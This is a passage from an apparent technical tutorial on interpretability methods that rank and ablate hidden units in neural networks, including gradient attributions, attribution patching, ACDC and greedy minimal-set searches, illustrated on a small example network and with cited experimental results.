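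Conductance depends on the order in which the activations rise. If the earlier layers raise h1 to 1 on the path to input A before h2 starts to rise, h1 gets the whole 4 and h2 gets 0. If h2 rises first, the scores are reversed. Both results satisfy completeness, so completeness alone does not determine how two units should share the credit. Conductance also depends on the baseline. A unit with the same activation at every point on the path has a conductance of zero, even if setting it to zero would ruin the prediction. In 2024, *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* applied conductance to a transformer that scores how well a document matches a search query. It explains that units that change only where the output stays flat are unimportant to the decision.

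### From heatmaps to hidden units

Gradient scores are best known from heatmaps, which colour each pixel of an image by its importance to a prediction. Many show the squared derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) point out in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* that such a map explains the slope of the output, not its value. It shows which pixels, if changed, would make a handwritten digit look more or less like a 3, but not what makes it a 3.

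Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments whose combined value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The second has the larger derivative because an extra dollar adds more there. But if someone invests 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000. Each contribution is the derivative multiplied by the amount invested, just as the gradient score multiplies a hidden unit's derivative by its value.

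The backward pass that produces a heatmap already computes the derivative for every hidden unit, so scoring hidden units takes little extra computation. Unlike pixel scores, hidden-unit scores can come from several layers, and each layer can account for the whole output separately, so adding scores across layers counts the same contribution more than once. On input A, for example, the path scores of h1 to h4 sum to 4, and so do the contributions of p, q, r and t. People tend to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the object they expect, and Ancona and colleagues warn that this favours explanations that match human expectations over those that match the network. A list of hidden units can't be judged by eye in this way, so it has to be tested by ablation.

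Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to weight times activation. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version, ε-LRP, is the same as activation times gradient when every nonlinearity is a ReLU. (The ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.) ε-LRP therefore has the same problem with saturation. On input B, p passes 8 back to h1, while q passes −8 to h1 and 4 to its own bias. So h1 scores 0 even though removing it would lower the output by 4, and LRP credits that 4 to the bias. Montavon and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, activation times gradient does sum to the output.

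DeepLIFT, a related method, handles this case correctly. It runs the network on both a reference input and the real one, and replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with its average slope between the two. With all activations at zero as the reference, the input to q's ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the average slope is ½. For p the average slope is 1. The score of h1 on input B is then 2 × (4 × 1 − 4 × ½) = 4, which matches the path score but takes only one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually agrees closely with integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply activations together, as transformers do in their attention layers.

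### How well the scores predict ablations

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with single ablations in Inception, an image network, using 100 images. For each image, they took the ten channels with the highest scores and measured how much removing each one lowered the logit of the predicted class. The gradient score had a correlation of 0.92 with this drop, conductance 0.79 and activation alone 0.07. In a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, the correlations were 0.99, 0.88 and 0.19.

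The researchers call the gradient score's lead an artefact, because removing one unit at a time is itself much like taking a gradient. That is a reason not to treat the test as a general measure of importance, but the test still suits a researcher who wants to know the effect of removing each unit on its own. The gradient score did better on it in both networks, so saturation evidently did little to distort the score for the channels they tested.

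Conductance did better than the gradient score when they used each to choose channels for a new classifier. With five channels, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over four sets of labels, was 69 per cent using conductance and 57 per cent using the gradient score. With 20 channels, the gap narrowed to 88 against 84 per cent. They also removed the channels with the highest conductance until Inception changed its prediction, which took an average of 3.7 channels out of 5,484 and never more than 16. They did not report this test for the gradient score, so we can't tell which score gives the smaller set of channels.

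Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether completeness makes path scores better at predicting the effect of changing many units at once, using a network that classifies handwritten digits. They took the tenth of a layer's units that had moved furthest from their reference values, reset them to those values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores. Averaging along the path gained nothing in the second layer, where the average error was 255.5 for integrated gradients and 255.3 for the plain gradient. DeepLIFT's error was 145.7, but only with an additional rule for cases that its basic version and integrated gradients both get wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against relying on the plain gradient, because saturation may be more severe in other networks.

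Completeness only guarantees the sum of the scores over a whole layer. Ancona and colleagues call a method accurate for sets of size n if the scores of any n features add up to the drop in output when those n are removed together. Single ablation is accurate for n = 1 and integrated gradients for all the features at once, but no method they studied is accurate for every n unless the network behaves linearly. In one of their digit networks, removing pixels in order of their single-ablation scores lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order given by integrated gradients lowered it more. Single ablations are therefore the natural reference for finding a few units that matter individually, and the gradient score approximates them with less computation.

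### Attribution patching and AtP*

In large language models, researchers often use counterfactual ablation, also known as activation patching. They might take one activation on the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" and replace it with its value from the same prompt about Beijing. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effect from the gradient:

estimated change = (n′ − n) × ∂L/∂n

n is the activation on the original prompt, n′ is its value on the second prompt, and L is the measure of the model's behaviour. If n′ = 0 and L is the output score, the result is the gradient score with its sign reversed.

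In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared these estimates with real patching in the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. They focused mainly on false negatives, which are components that matter but get a low estimate. Their procedure patches the components with the highest estimates, which soon reveals any overestimates, but a component with too low an estimate may never be tested. They identified two causes of false negatives and proposed a fix for each, which together give the method AtP*.

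One cause of false negatives is saturation in attention. A transformer's attention weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. To compute them, it scores each token by comparing a query vector with the token's key vector, and a softmax turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes in the scores hardly affect it. Suppose there are two tokens and one scores 8 higher than the other, so that its weight is 0.9997. If patching its key changes the difference from 8 to −8, the weight falls to 0.0003, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of only about 0.005. AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This removed most of the false negatives among attention components on the prompts that Kramár and colleagues examined.

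The other cause is that a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can nearly cancel. For example, a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9 give a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, and the unit drops far down the ranking.

The repair, called GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and recomputes the scores each time. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 10. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of these estimates, with a small correction for the run that blocks the unit's own layer. In the example, the result is about 0.9 in a 12-layer network and about 0.3 in a 36-layer one. These averages are poor estimates of the unit's effect because they depend on the network's depth. They are still large enough to get the unit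 tested by real patching.

Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop improved most on one pair of prompts. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its improvement must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs of prompts, because a unit whose effects cancel on one pair often shows a clear effect on others.

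Neither repair would find h1 on input B. The small network has no attention. Its cancelling paths run through p and q, which are in the same layer, so GradDrop would block both or neither. AtP* is still a way to choose which components to test. To check how much it has missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

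### Gradient scores in Llama

Shilov and colleagues used the gradient score to search Llama-3.1-8B for the neuron groups described earlier. For each neuron at the last token of a prompt, they computed the absolute value of the activation times the derivative of the predicted token's log probability. To check the method, they tried to recover neurons in layer 18 that another team had identified as performing addition. That team had found directions in the layer's activations that carry the arithmetic and picked the neurons whose output weights lined up with those directions, so its list did not depend on gradient scores.

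Shilov and colleagues averaged the gradient scores over 256 prompts of each type and kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer.

| Type of problem | Known neurons | Found among the top 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

The layer has more than 14,000 neurons, so 40 chosen at random would be unlikely to include even one from the list. The gradient score clearly finds relevant neurons, but it missed 11 of the 28 for addition, and each top 40 contained between 20 and 27 neurons that were not on the list. Some of those may be errors, and others may matter in ways the other team's method could not detect. The two methods largely agree, but because the list came from weights and directions rather than from ablating each neuron, the test doesn't show how accurately gradient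 scores predict ablations.

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring neurons. They used each score to pick the top five neurons in every layer for a million prompts, then grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then counted how many of 852,263 prompts had a group that passed their ablation tests for necessity and sufficiency in at least one layer. The table gives the results for the first 10,000 groups.

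| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the predicted token's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token's log probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
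| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
| Groups with neurons shuffled between them | 2.91% |

Scores based only on activations did no better than shuffled groups. A neuron can be very active without affecting the prediction, as the low correlations in Dhamdhere and colleagues' study also suggest. The gradient alone did much better, and multiplying it by the activation added more than three percentage points. The choice of output score made less difference. The margin did slightly worse than log probability, although it is the safer measure of damage after an ablation, as explained earlier. The experiment's ablation tests may have favoured log probability because they used KL divergence, which depends on all the tokens. The comparison also covers a whole procedure for finding groups, so a score with a higher percentage may not be better at ranking the neurons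 behind one prediction.

### How many units carry a prediction

Once every unit has a score, a natural next step is to count how many units account for most of the prediction, for example 90 per cent of it. The answer depends on how the count treats negative scores. On input A, the second-layer units contribute 8 (p), −4 (q), 1 (r) and −1 (t) to an output of 4. There are three totals of which to take 90 per cent:

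| Total | Value | 90 per cent | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 4 | 3.6 | 1 (p) |
| Positive contributions only | 9 | 8.1 | 2 (p and r) |
| Absolute values | 14 | 12.6 | 3 (p, q and either r or t) |

In a language model, the count depends heavily on how the contributions are totalled. Oskin counted the components needed to reach 90 per cent of the total in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 components. The median over 115 predictions was 53 for the net sum, as mentioned earlier, 11,974 for positive contributions only, and 23,971 for absolute values, which is about 450 times the count for the net sum. These contributions are the direct terms that add up to the predicted token's logit. They leave out effects through later layers, which a gradient score would include, but positive and negative scores of either kind can cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues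 added up the ablation scores of all the channels in their sentiment network, and on most inputs the net sum was far smaller than the sum of absolute values.

The choice of percentage matters much less than the choice of total. In the five models where Oskin checked this, lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 per cent reduced the net count by about a fifth, and raising it to 99 per cent increased the count by about a fifth.

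Oskin favours the net sum, arguing that most of the opposing contributions are not specific to the predicted token. To test this, he collected pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, so the token predicted in one passage loses in the other. Removing eight of the components that most supported the winning token changed the prediction in 30 to 72 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight of those that most opposed the losing token made it win in only 8 to 26 per cent, and he reports that the same would happen with any other token.

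Shilov and colleagues reached a different result in Llama-3.1-8B. Of the neuron groups they classified, 19.5 per cent mainly suppressed particular tokens, such as the pair that suppresses "fractions". A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers warn that some may be wrong. They searched a larger model for recurring groups, whereas Oskin looked for components that decide between two specific tokens, so both results may be correct. But if such groups are common, a count based on the net sum can omit units that help determine the output. In the small network, p contributes twice the final score, so it passes the 90 per cent mark alone. The count therefore omits q, even though q cancels half of p's contribution.

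The sign is also useful for ranking. Oskin removed the highest-ranked components under three rankings and divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits. With 16 components removed, this ratio was 5.1 for the signed ranking, 2.9 for the ranking by absolute contribution and 3.0 for the ranking by activation. The test somewhat favours the signed ranking, because that ranking selects components that raise the predicted token's logit, and removing them lowers that logit and so increases the ratio. Ranking by absolute value mixes supporting and opposing components, and removing them together can leave the prediction almost unchanged. A researcher who wanted to use Shilov and colleagues' absolute scores to choose neurons for removal would first have to restore the signs.

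## Tracing back from the output one layer at a time

A gradient score adds up a unit's effects over every path to the output. On input A, where h = (1, 1, 1, 0.5) and y = 4, the effects of h1 through p and q cancel, so h1 scores 0. A layer-by-layer search never computes this total, because it treats each unit it picks as a new output.

### Step-wise sensitivity analysis

Dimanov and Jamnik (2018) proposed a search of this kind in *Step-wise Sensitivity Analysis*, a conference submission. It works as follows:

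1. Approximate the output by a linear function of the activations in the layer below.
2. Keep the units whose weights in this function are outliers, meaning that they are far from the rest.
3. Do the same for each unit kept, using the layer below that one, and continue down the network.
4. Combine the results from many inputs and join the units into a dependency graph, which links each unit to the units it depends on.

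If f is the activation of the unit under study and aⱼ are the activations below it, the linear approximation is

f(a′) ≈ f(a) + Σⱼ wⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ), with wⱼ = ∂f/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU unit, each wⱼ is the unit's weight on input j if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, so the search stops at inactive units. The input therefore affects the result mainly by determining which units are active.

Approximating one layer at a time also avoids some of the error in an end-to-end gradient. On input B, where h = (2, 0, 1, 0.5), the gradient score for h1 is 0 because of saturation. But p is linear in h1 from 0 to 2, so the slope of p gives exactly how much p falls when h1 is set to zero. Only a unit's own kink can make the approximation of that unit inaccurate, while an end-to-end gradient can be inaccurate because of a kink in any later layer.

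Dimanov and Jamnik look for outliers because they expect the network to store a piece of information in a few units, rather than in one unit or the whole layer. Combining many inputs then describes the model instead of explaining one prediction. Their graph contained subgraphs that generalized across 10 classes and that they could cluster into semantically related groups. They present this as a first step towards describing a network's learned representations as decision trees.

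A shared subgraph could mean that several classes use the same visual feature. It could also consist of units that have large weights and are active on almost any image, like the general-purpose neurons that Shilov and colleagues had to control for in Llama. Removing the subgraph and comparing the damage on related and unrelated classes would help distinguish these two explanations.

Other work on image networks makes it plausible that related inputs use overlapping sets of units. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, 2021) describes an earlier finding that the pathways of active neurons overlap significantly for inputs of the same class. Another team used pruning to find pathways through VGG-16, an image classifier, that preserved the prediction at a sparsity of about 87 per cent. These pathways differed between classes and for adversarial inputs,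 which are images altered to fool the network. Unlike this pruning method, picking outlier weights includes no direct check that the selected units preserve the prediction, so a dependency graph built that way may be neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction.

In his 2020 Cambridge thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning*, Dimanov modified the parameters of a trained model to show that an input feature's apparent importance doesn't reliably indicate whether the model is fair. This is a reason to look inside the network. The thesis presents two frameworks, DGINN and CME, that break a network's function into parts, and reports that they can extract the representation of a specific class from 5 per cent of the parameters. That figure shows how compact the representation is, but not whether the network could classify without those parameters.

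### The search on inputs A and B

The first step on input A approximates y in terms of the second layer. The weights of p, q, r and t are 4, −4, 1 and −2, so p and q tie for the largest absolute value. Multiplying each weight by its unit's activation gives the unit's contribution, which breaks the tie in favour of p. The table shows the largest contribution at each step, along with any that tie with it.

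| Step | Contributions on A | Kept on A | Contributions on B | Kept on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From y to the second layer | p 8, q −4, r 1, t −1 | p | p 8, q −4, r 1, t −1 | p |
| From p to the first layer | h1 1, h2 1, h3 0, h4 0 | h1 and h2 | h1 2, h2 0, h3 0, h4 0 | h1 |

Both answers match the ablation results, whereas the gradient score is 0 for both units on both inputs. Ranking by weight alone would also have kept h2 on input B, where it is inactive.

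The combined dependency graph links p to y and h1 to p on both inputs, and h2 to p on only one. It describes the network better than the graph for either input alone. But it cannot show that h1 and h2 can replace each other on A, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the prediction on A needs both.

### Cancelled paths, lost units and cut-offs

The search finds h1 and h2 because it ignores the path through q, but ignoring that path can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose q had no bias, so that q = ReLU(h1 + h2), and take the input h = (1, 1, 1, 0). Then p and q are both 2, their contributions of 8 and −8 cancel, and y = 1 comes entirely from h3. The search still picks p, and then h1 and h2. Removing h1, h2 or both leaves y at 1, while removing h3, which the search dropped at the first step, brings y to 0. The gradient scores of 0, 0, 1 and 0 are correct in this case.

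The search from p downwards gives the same result in this network as in the original, because p has the same inputs and weights in both. Selecting units by the absolute size of their contribution would at least put q in the graph and show that two paths oppose each other. The researcher would still have to remove h1 and h2 together to find out whether the paths cancel completely.

A mistake near the output also affects everything below it. Once the search drops r, it never examines h3, even though removing h3 lowers y by 1 on input A. The chance of a mistake grows with depth. If each step followed the right unit 90 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, all ten steps in a chain would be right only about 35 per cent of the time.

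The search can also miss a unit whose influence spreads across many units before reaching the output. Suppose one unit contributes 2 to the output and ten others contribute 0.5 each, and all ten get their activation from a single unit in the layer below. That lower unit is responsible for 5 of the total 7. A search that keeps only the largest contributor drops the ten units, so it never reaches the lower unit that feeds them. A gradient score would add the ten small effects and rank the lower unit first.

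The researcher must also decide what counts as an outlier. One possible rule keeps inputs more than two standard deviations above the mean contribution. Suppose a fraction f of a unit's inputs contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. Each contributor is then

√((1 − f) / f)

standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 2 only when f is below one fifth. On input A, h1 and h2 make up half of p's four inputs, so they are one standard deviation above the mean and the rule would drop both. A stricter cut-off does more than shorten the list of units: it makes the search blind to evenly shared work. In a layer where half the units contribute equally, the rule would keep none of them.

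### Removing connections with ACDC

A search can also go backwards from the output by ablation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known version, ACDC, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It treats the network as a graph of components and removes the connections between them one at a time. What remains is the circuit, the part of the graph that produces the behaviour. With G as the full graph and H as the current circuit, the algorithm is:

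1. Set H equal to G and order the components so that those nearest the output come first.
2. For the next component v, take a connection from an earlier component w and remove it temporarily. To do this, give v the activation that w has on a counterfactual prompt, while every other component still connected to w receives its normal activation.
3. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the outputs of G and H. If the rise is less than a threshold τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise restore the connection.
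4. Repeat for all of v's incoming connections, then for every remaining component.

ACDC visits components in the same order as Dimanov and Jamnik's search, but it always measures the final output. It therefore keeps a connection into p only if the connection affects the prediction, not just p. Early decisions still affect later ones because ACDC makes each measurement with the earlier removals in place. Even the order in which it tries a component's incoming connections can change the result.

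The small network has ten connections, four into y and six into the second layer. In this example, the search uses input A, zero as the replacement value, and τ = 2. It measures damage by the distance between the circuit's output and the original 4 instead of KL divergence. Removing the connection from p to y changes y to −4, and removing the one from q instead changes y to 8, so the search keeps both. Removing the connection from r lowers y to 3, which increases the damage by only 1, so the search discards it. Removing the connection from t then brings y back to 4, so the search discards that one too.

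At the next layer, removing the connection from h1 to p lowers p to 1, while q still receives its normal input and stays at 1. This drops y from 4 to 0, so ACDC keeps the connection. Removing h1 entirely would have had no effect on y, because p and q would have fallen together. Cutting connections separately prevents this cancellation, which is why ACDC finds h1 and h2 on input A and single-unit ablation doesn't. The final circuit has six connections, all among h1, h2, p, q and y.

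For the same reason, ACDC reports paths that cancel completely. In the network where q has no bias, removing any one connection on the paths through p and q changes the output, because the opposing path is no longer cancelled. ACDC therefore keeps all these connections, although removing them together would have no effect. With a threshold below 1, it also keeps h3, which the search from p missed.

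Changing the threshold gives very different circuits on input A:

| Threshold τ | Connections kept | First-layer units in the circuit | Circuit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | h1, h2, h3, h4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | h1, h2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | none | 0 |

In the last row, ACDC keeps only the connection from p to y and removes everything that feeds p, so the network no longer predicts the class. All the removals passed because each one either raised the damage by less than 5 or lowered it. The threshold τ limits only the damage added by each removal, and the total can reach τ times the number of removals, so a researcher has to test the finished circuit as a whole. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise reports that in practice small changes to the threshold can yield different structures, and that a circuit may also vary with the input data.

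Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. In one task, GPT-2 small receives a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should complete it with a number above 32. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 connections. The earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. The test showed that a program could reproduce a result that had taken researchers considerable work, but not that the manual circuit was complete, since that circuit was the standard of comparison.

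*Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, 2024) intervenes on paths in image networks and builds a causal graph from the effects. In one example, the classifier ResNet18 mistakes a white wolf for a Malamute, a breed of dog, and the top two nodes of the graph correspond to a Malamute's head and body. Ahmad reports that other methods fail on this image or highlight noisy features. This is one hard image, though, and the comparison relies on how the highlighted regions look.

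### What has replaced ACDC

ACDC's components are attention heads and whole blocks of units, so its circuits don't identify individual hidden units. Applying it to units directly would be very slow, because it tests each connection with a separate run. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks of 3,072 units, which makes more than 600 million possible connections between units in different blocks.

Newer methods estimate all the effects at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) estimate the effect of removing the connection from w to v as

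(a′ − a) × ∂L/∂(input of v)

where a is w's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the counterfactual one, and L is the output score. (If a component has several outputs, the formula adds up the products.) Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. The formula applies the same approximation as a gradient score, but to one connection at a time. On input A with zeros as replacements, it correctly estimates that removing the connection from h1 to p lowers y by 4, and that removing the one from h1 to q raises y by 4. Keeping connections separate therefore preserves what the layer-by-layer search gained, without requiring a choice at every layer.

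Saturation can still distort the estimates. On input B, the formula predicts that removing the connection from h1 to q would raise y by 8, but the actual rise is 4. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced such errors by averaging the slope along a path, as integrated gradients does. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than those from the plain gradient, even though both overlapped heavily with circuits found by direct intervention. Two circuits can therefore share most of their components and still differ in how well they match the model.

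In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give every connection an adjustable strength and use gradient descent to turn off as many connections as possible while preserving the output. Because all the strengths change together, this can in principle remove cancelled paths that ACDC keeps. In the network where q has no bias, lowering the connections from p and q to y by the same proportion never changes y, so the method can reduce both to zero. On GPT-2, its circuits were as faithful as those from earlier methods but had less than half as many connections. Mueller and colleagues later found in their benchmark that gradient-based scoring and learned connection strengths located circuits best, so ACDC is now mainly used for comparison.

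Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) bring back dependency graphs in a more exact form in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace a language model's blocks of units with a trained substitute built from sparse features. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalization fixed, so the input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features. They prune the graph according to each feature's influence on the output. To compute influence, they take the absolute value of every contribution, scale the values entering each feature to sum to 1, multiply them along each path to the output, and add up the results.

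On input A, with q's bias left out, this calculation gives h1 and h2 an influence of 0.43 each and h3 and h4 0.07 each. It would also find the unit that feeds ten small contributors, giving it an influence of 5/7. Absolute values keep opposing paths from cancelling, which is again misleading in the network where q has no bias. There, h1 and h2 would each get an influence of 0.47, and h3, the only unit that matters, would get 0.06. The graph also describes the substitute model, whose features may not match how the original computes its output.

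### Tracing groups of neurons

A graph of individual units is hard to read when several of them have the same function. Kwon (2025) argues in *Granular Concept Circuits* that studying single neurons overlooks concepts spread over several neurons and layers. An earlier method, VCC, represents the concepts in each layer as directions in activation space and analyses how they connect from layer to layer. According to Kwon, these directions do not align with the network's structure, which makes it hard to locate a concept in particular units.

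*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups the neurons themselves, so each group still has a definite location. It identifies core neurons, clusters them by their shared functional relationships, and connects the groups across layers in a hierarchical circuit. Grouping makes the circuit easier to interpret and reduces computation. It also helps with polysemantic neurons, whose roles may be clearer from the other neurons they work with. Cao and colleagues use the circuits to investigate how a network handles individual images and to label concepts automatically.

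In the small network, h1 and h2 feed p and q with identical weights, so it would be natural to group them. Removing the group lowers y by 4 on both inputs, although on B the whole effect comes from h1. Removing a group can therefore reveal an effect that removing its members one at a time misses, but we still have to test the members within the group to find which ones a particular prediction depends on.

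## Removing or adding units one at a time

Removing h1 and h2 together shows that the pair matters, but not whether the prediction depends on both units. A sequential search can show this. ACDC is a sequential search over connections, which it tries in a fixed order. The searches in this section work on whole units, and most use the latest measurements to choose the next unit.

We write y(S) for the output score when the units in S keep their activations and the other units under test are set to zero. On input A, where h = (1, 1, 1, 0.5), the units under test are h1 to h4. Keeping all four gives y = 4, and keeping none gives y = 0.

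### Backward elimination and forward selection

Backward elimination looks for a small sufficient set by starting from the whole network:

1. Let S contain every unit under test, and choose the lowest acceptable score.
2. For each unit in S, measure the score with that unit removed as well.
3. If the highest of these scores is acceptable, remove that unit for good and return to step 2. Otherwise stop and return S.

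Suppose the set has to keep 90 per cent of the score on input A, so y must stay at 3.6 or more.

| Units in S | y without h1 | y without h2 | y without h3 | y without h4 | Unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3, h4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | h4 |
| h1, h2, h3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | – | h1 |
| h2, h3 | – | 1 | 4 | – | h3 |
| h2 | – | 0 | – | – | none |

The search ends with h2 alone. h1 and h2 tie in the second row, and if the tie breaks the other way, the search ends with h1 alone. Both answers are correct, but you can't tell from a single run that the other one exists.

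Forward selection works in the opposite direction:

1. Start with S empty.
2. For each unit outside S, measure the score with that unit added.
3. Add the unit that gives the highest score. Stop when the score is acceptable or when no addition raises it. Otherwise return to step 2.

On input A, adding h1 or h2 gives 4, adding h3 gives 1 and adding h4 gives −1. The search takes h1 or h2 and stops after one step.

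Forward selection is quick when a small set is enough, but it can miss units that only have an effect together. For example, if the output score is q instead of y, then q = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) = 1 on input A. Adding either h1 or h2 to an empty set leaves q at 0, so forward selection stops without selecting either unit. Backward elimination keeps both units, because removing either one lowers q from 1 to 0.

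### Removing the most damaging unit first

A search for a necessary set removes units until the prediction is lost:

1. Start with every unit in place.
2. For each remaining unit, measure the score with that unit removed as well.
3. Remove the unit whose loss leaves the lowest score. Stop when the prediction changes. Otherwise return to step 2.

On input A, removing h3 leaves y at 3, the lowest of the four scores, so the search removes h3 first. Removing h1 or h2 next would leave y at 3, and removing h4 would raise it to 4, so the search removes h1. It then removes h2, which brings y to −1. The search has removed three units, although removing only h1 and h2 would have been enough to bring y to 0.

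The search removes h3 because h1 and h2 mask each other's importance while both are present. The error can be much larger. If ten units that contribute 0.1 each replaced h3, the search would remove all ten before h1 or h2.

A final pass repairs this by putting each removed unit back in turn and removing it again only if the prediction returns. On input A, putting h3 back raises y only to 0, so h3 can stay. Putting h1 or h2 back as well would raise y to 4, so both have to stay out. The pass also restores all ten small units in the larger example.

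A researcher can trim a sufficient set in the same way, by removing each member in turn and keeping it out if the score remains acceptable. One pass may not be enough, so the researcher has to repeat it until no more units are removed. Suppose a simpler search goes through the units in order from h1 to h4 and removes each one if y stays at 3.6 or more without it. It removes h1, which leaves y at 4. It keeps h2 and h3, because removing them would lower y to 0 and 3 respectively. Then it removes h4, which raises y to 5. The set is now h2 and h3, but h3 was needed only to offset h4. A second pass removes h3 and leaves y at 4.

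### Four meanings of "minimal"

Even after repeated passes, the set may be larger than necessary. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a six-node network that reads two bits, x1 and x2. Node v1 equals x2, and v2 and v3 both equal x1. Nodes v4 and v5 are both 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise, and v6 is always 0. The output is 1 when an odd number of nodes are 1. Because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the output always equals x2. A set of nodes passes the test if it gives the same output as the whole network on every input.

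| Grade | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular member breaks the set | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single member breaks it | v1, v2 and v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of members breaks it | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller set passes the test | v1 |

A search that removes one node at a time can drop v6 but then gets stuck with five nodes, even though v1 alone would be enough. It cannot remove v1, and removing any of the other four leaves that node's partner uncancelled.

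The small network has the same problem when q has no bias, because p and q cancel. On the input h = (1, 1, 1, 0), the output is 1, but removing p gives −7 and removing q gives 9. If the output must stay close to 1, the search gets stuck because it can't remove either unit alone, even though removing both would change nothing. If the network only has to keep predicting the same class, the search can remove q and then p.

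Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass finds a subset-minimal set if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a set that passes the test never makes it fail. The pass keeps a unit only if the current set fails without it. Later steps only remove units, so the final set also fails without that unit. Any smaller set inside the final one lacks at least one such unit, and therefore fails.

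The test "does the network still predict the class?" is not monotonic on input A. Keeping h3 alone gives y = 1, but adding h4 lowers y to 0. If h4 always stays on and the search varies only h1, h2 and h3, the test becomes monotonic. Any set containing h1 or h2 is then sufficient, and the network no longer predicts the class when both are removed.

With a monotonic test, every sufficient set must share a member with every necessary set. Otherwise the whole sufficient set would remain after the necessary set was removed, and the prediction would be preserved. Hadad and colleagues use this to put a lower limit on the size of a sufficient set. They collect small sets whose removal breaks the test, then find the smallest set that contains a member of each. On image classifiers, with removals of up to three components, the sets from the one-at-a-time search were sometimes the same size as this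 limit, so they were as small as possible.

The test can be made monotonic by requiring a set to match the network over a whole range of inputs, and for every combination of activations that the removed units could take in that range. A verification program has to prove this, because sampling inputs can't. Even when the proof covered only the inputs, it made a large difference. In a digit classifier, only 19 per cent of the sets that passed on sampled inputs stayed within the permitted error for all small changes to those inputs. All the sets found with the verifier did, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons against 12.6. But each search took about ten minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest current models.

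### When greedy search is close to the best

A search is greedy if it takes the best single step each time without looking further ahead. Forward selection is greedy, and under two conditions it can't do badly. Let F(S) be the score of a set S, with F = 0 for the empty set. The first condition is that adding a unit never lowers F. The second is that F is submodular, meaning that a unit adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

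F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T) whenever S is contained in T and i is outside T

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that choosing k units greedily then gives at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best score any k units can reach.

To prove this, let g be the gap between the current score and the best score for k units. Adding all the units of the best set would close the gap, because adding units never lowers the score. By submodularity, together they add no more than the sum of what each would add by itself, so at least one of them adds g/k or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/k or less. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best score, which is less than 1/e of it.

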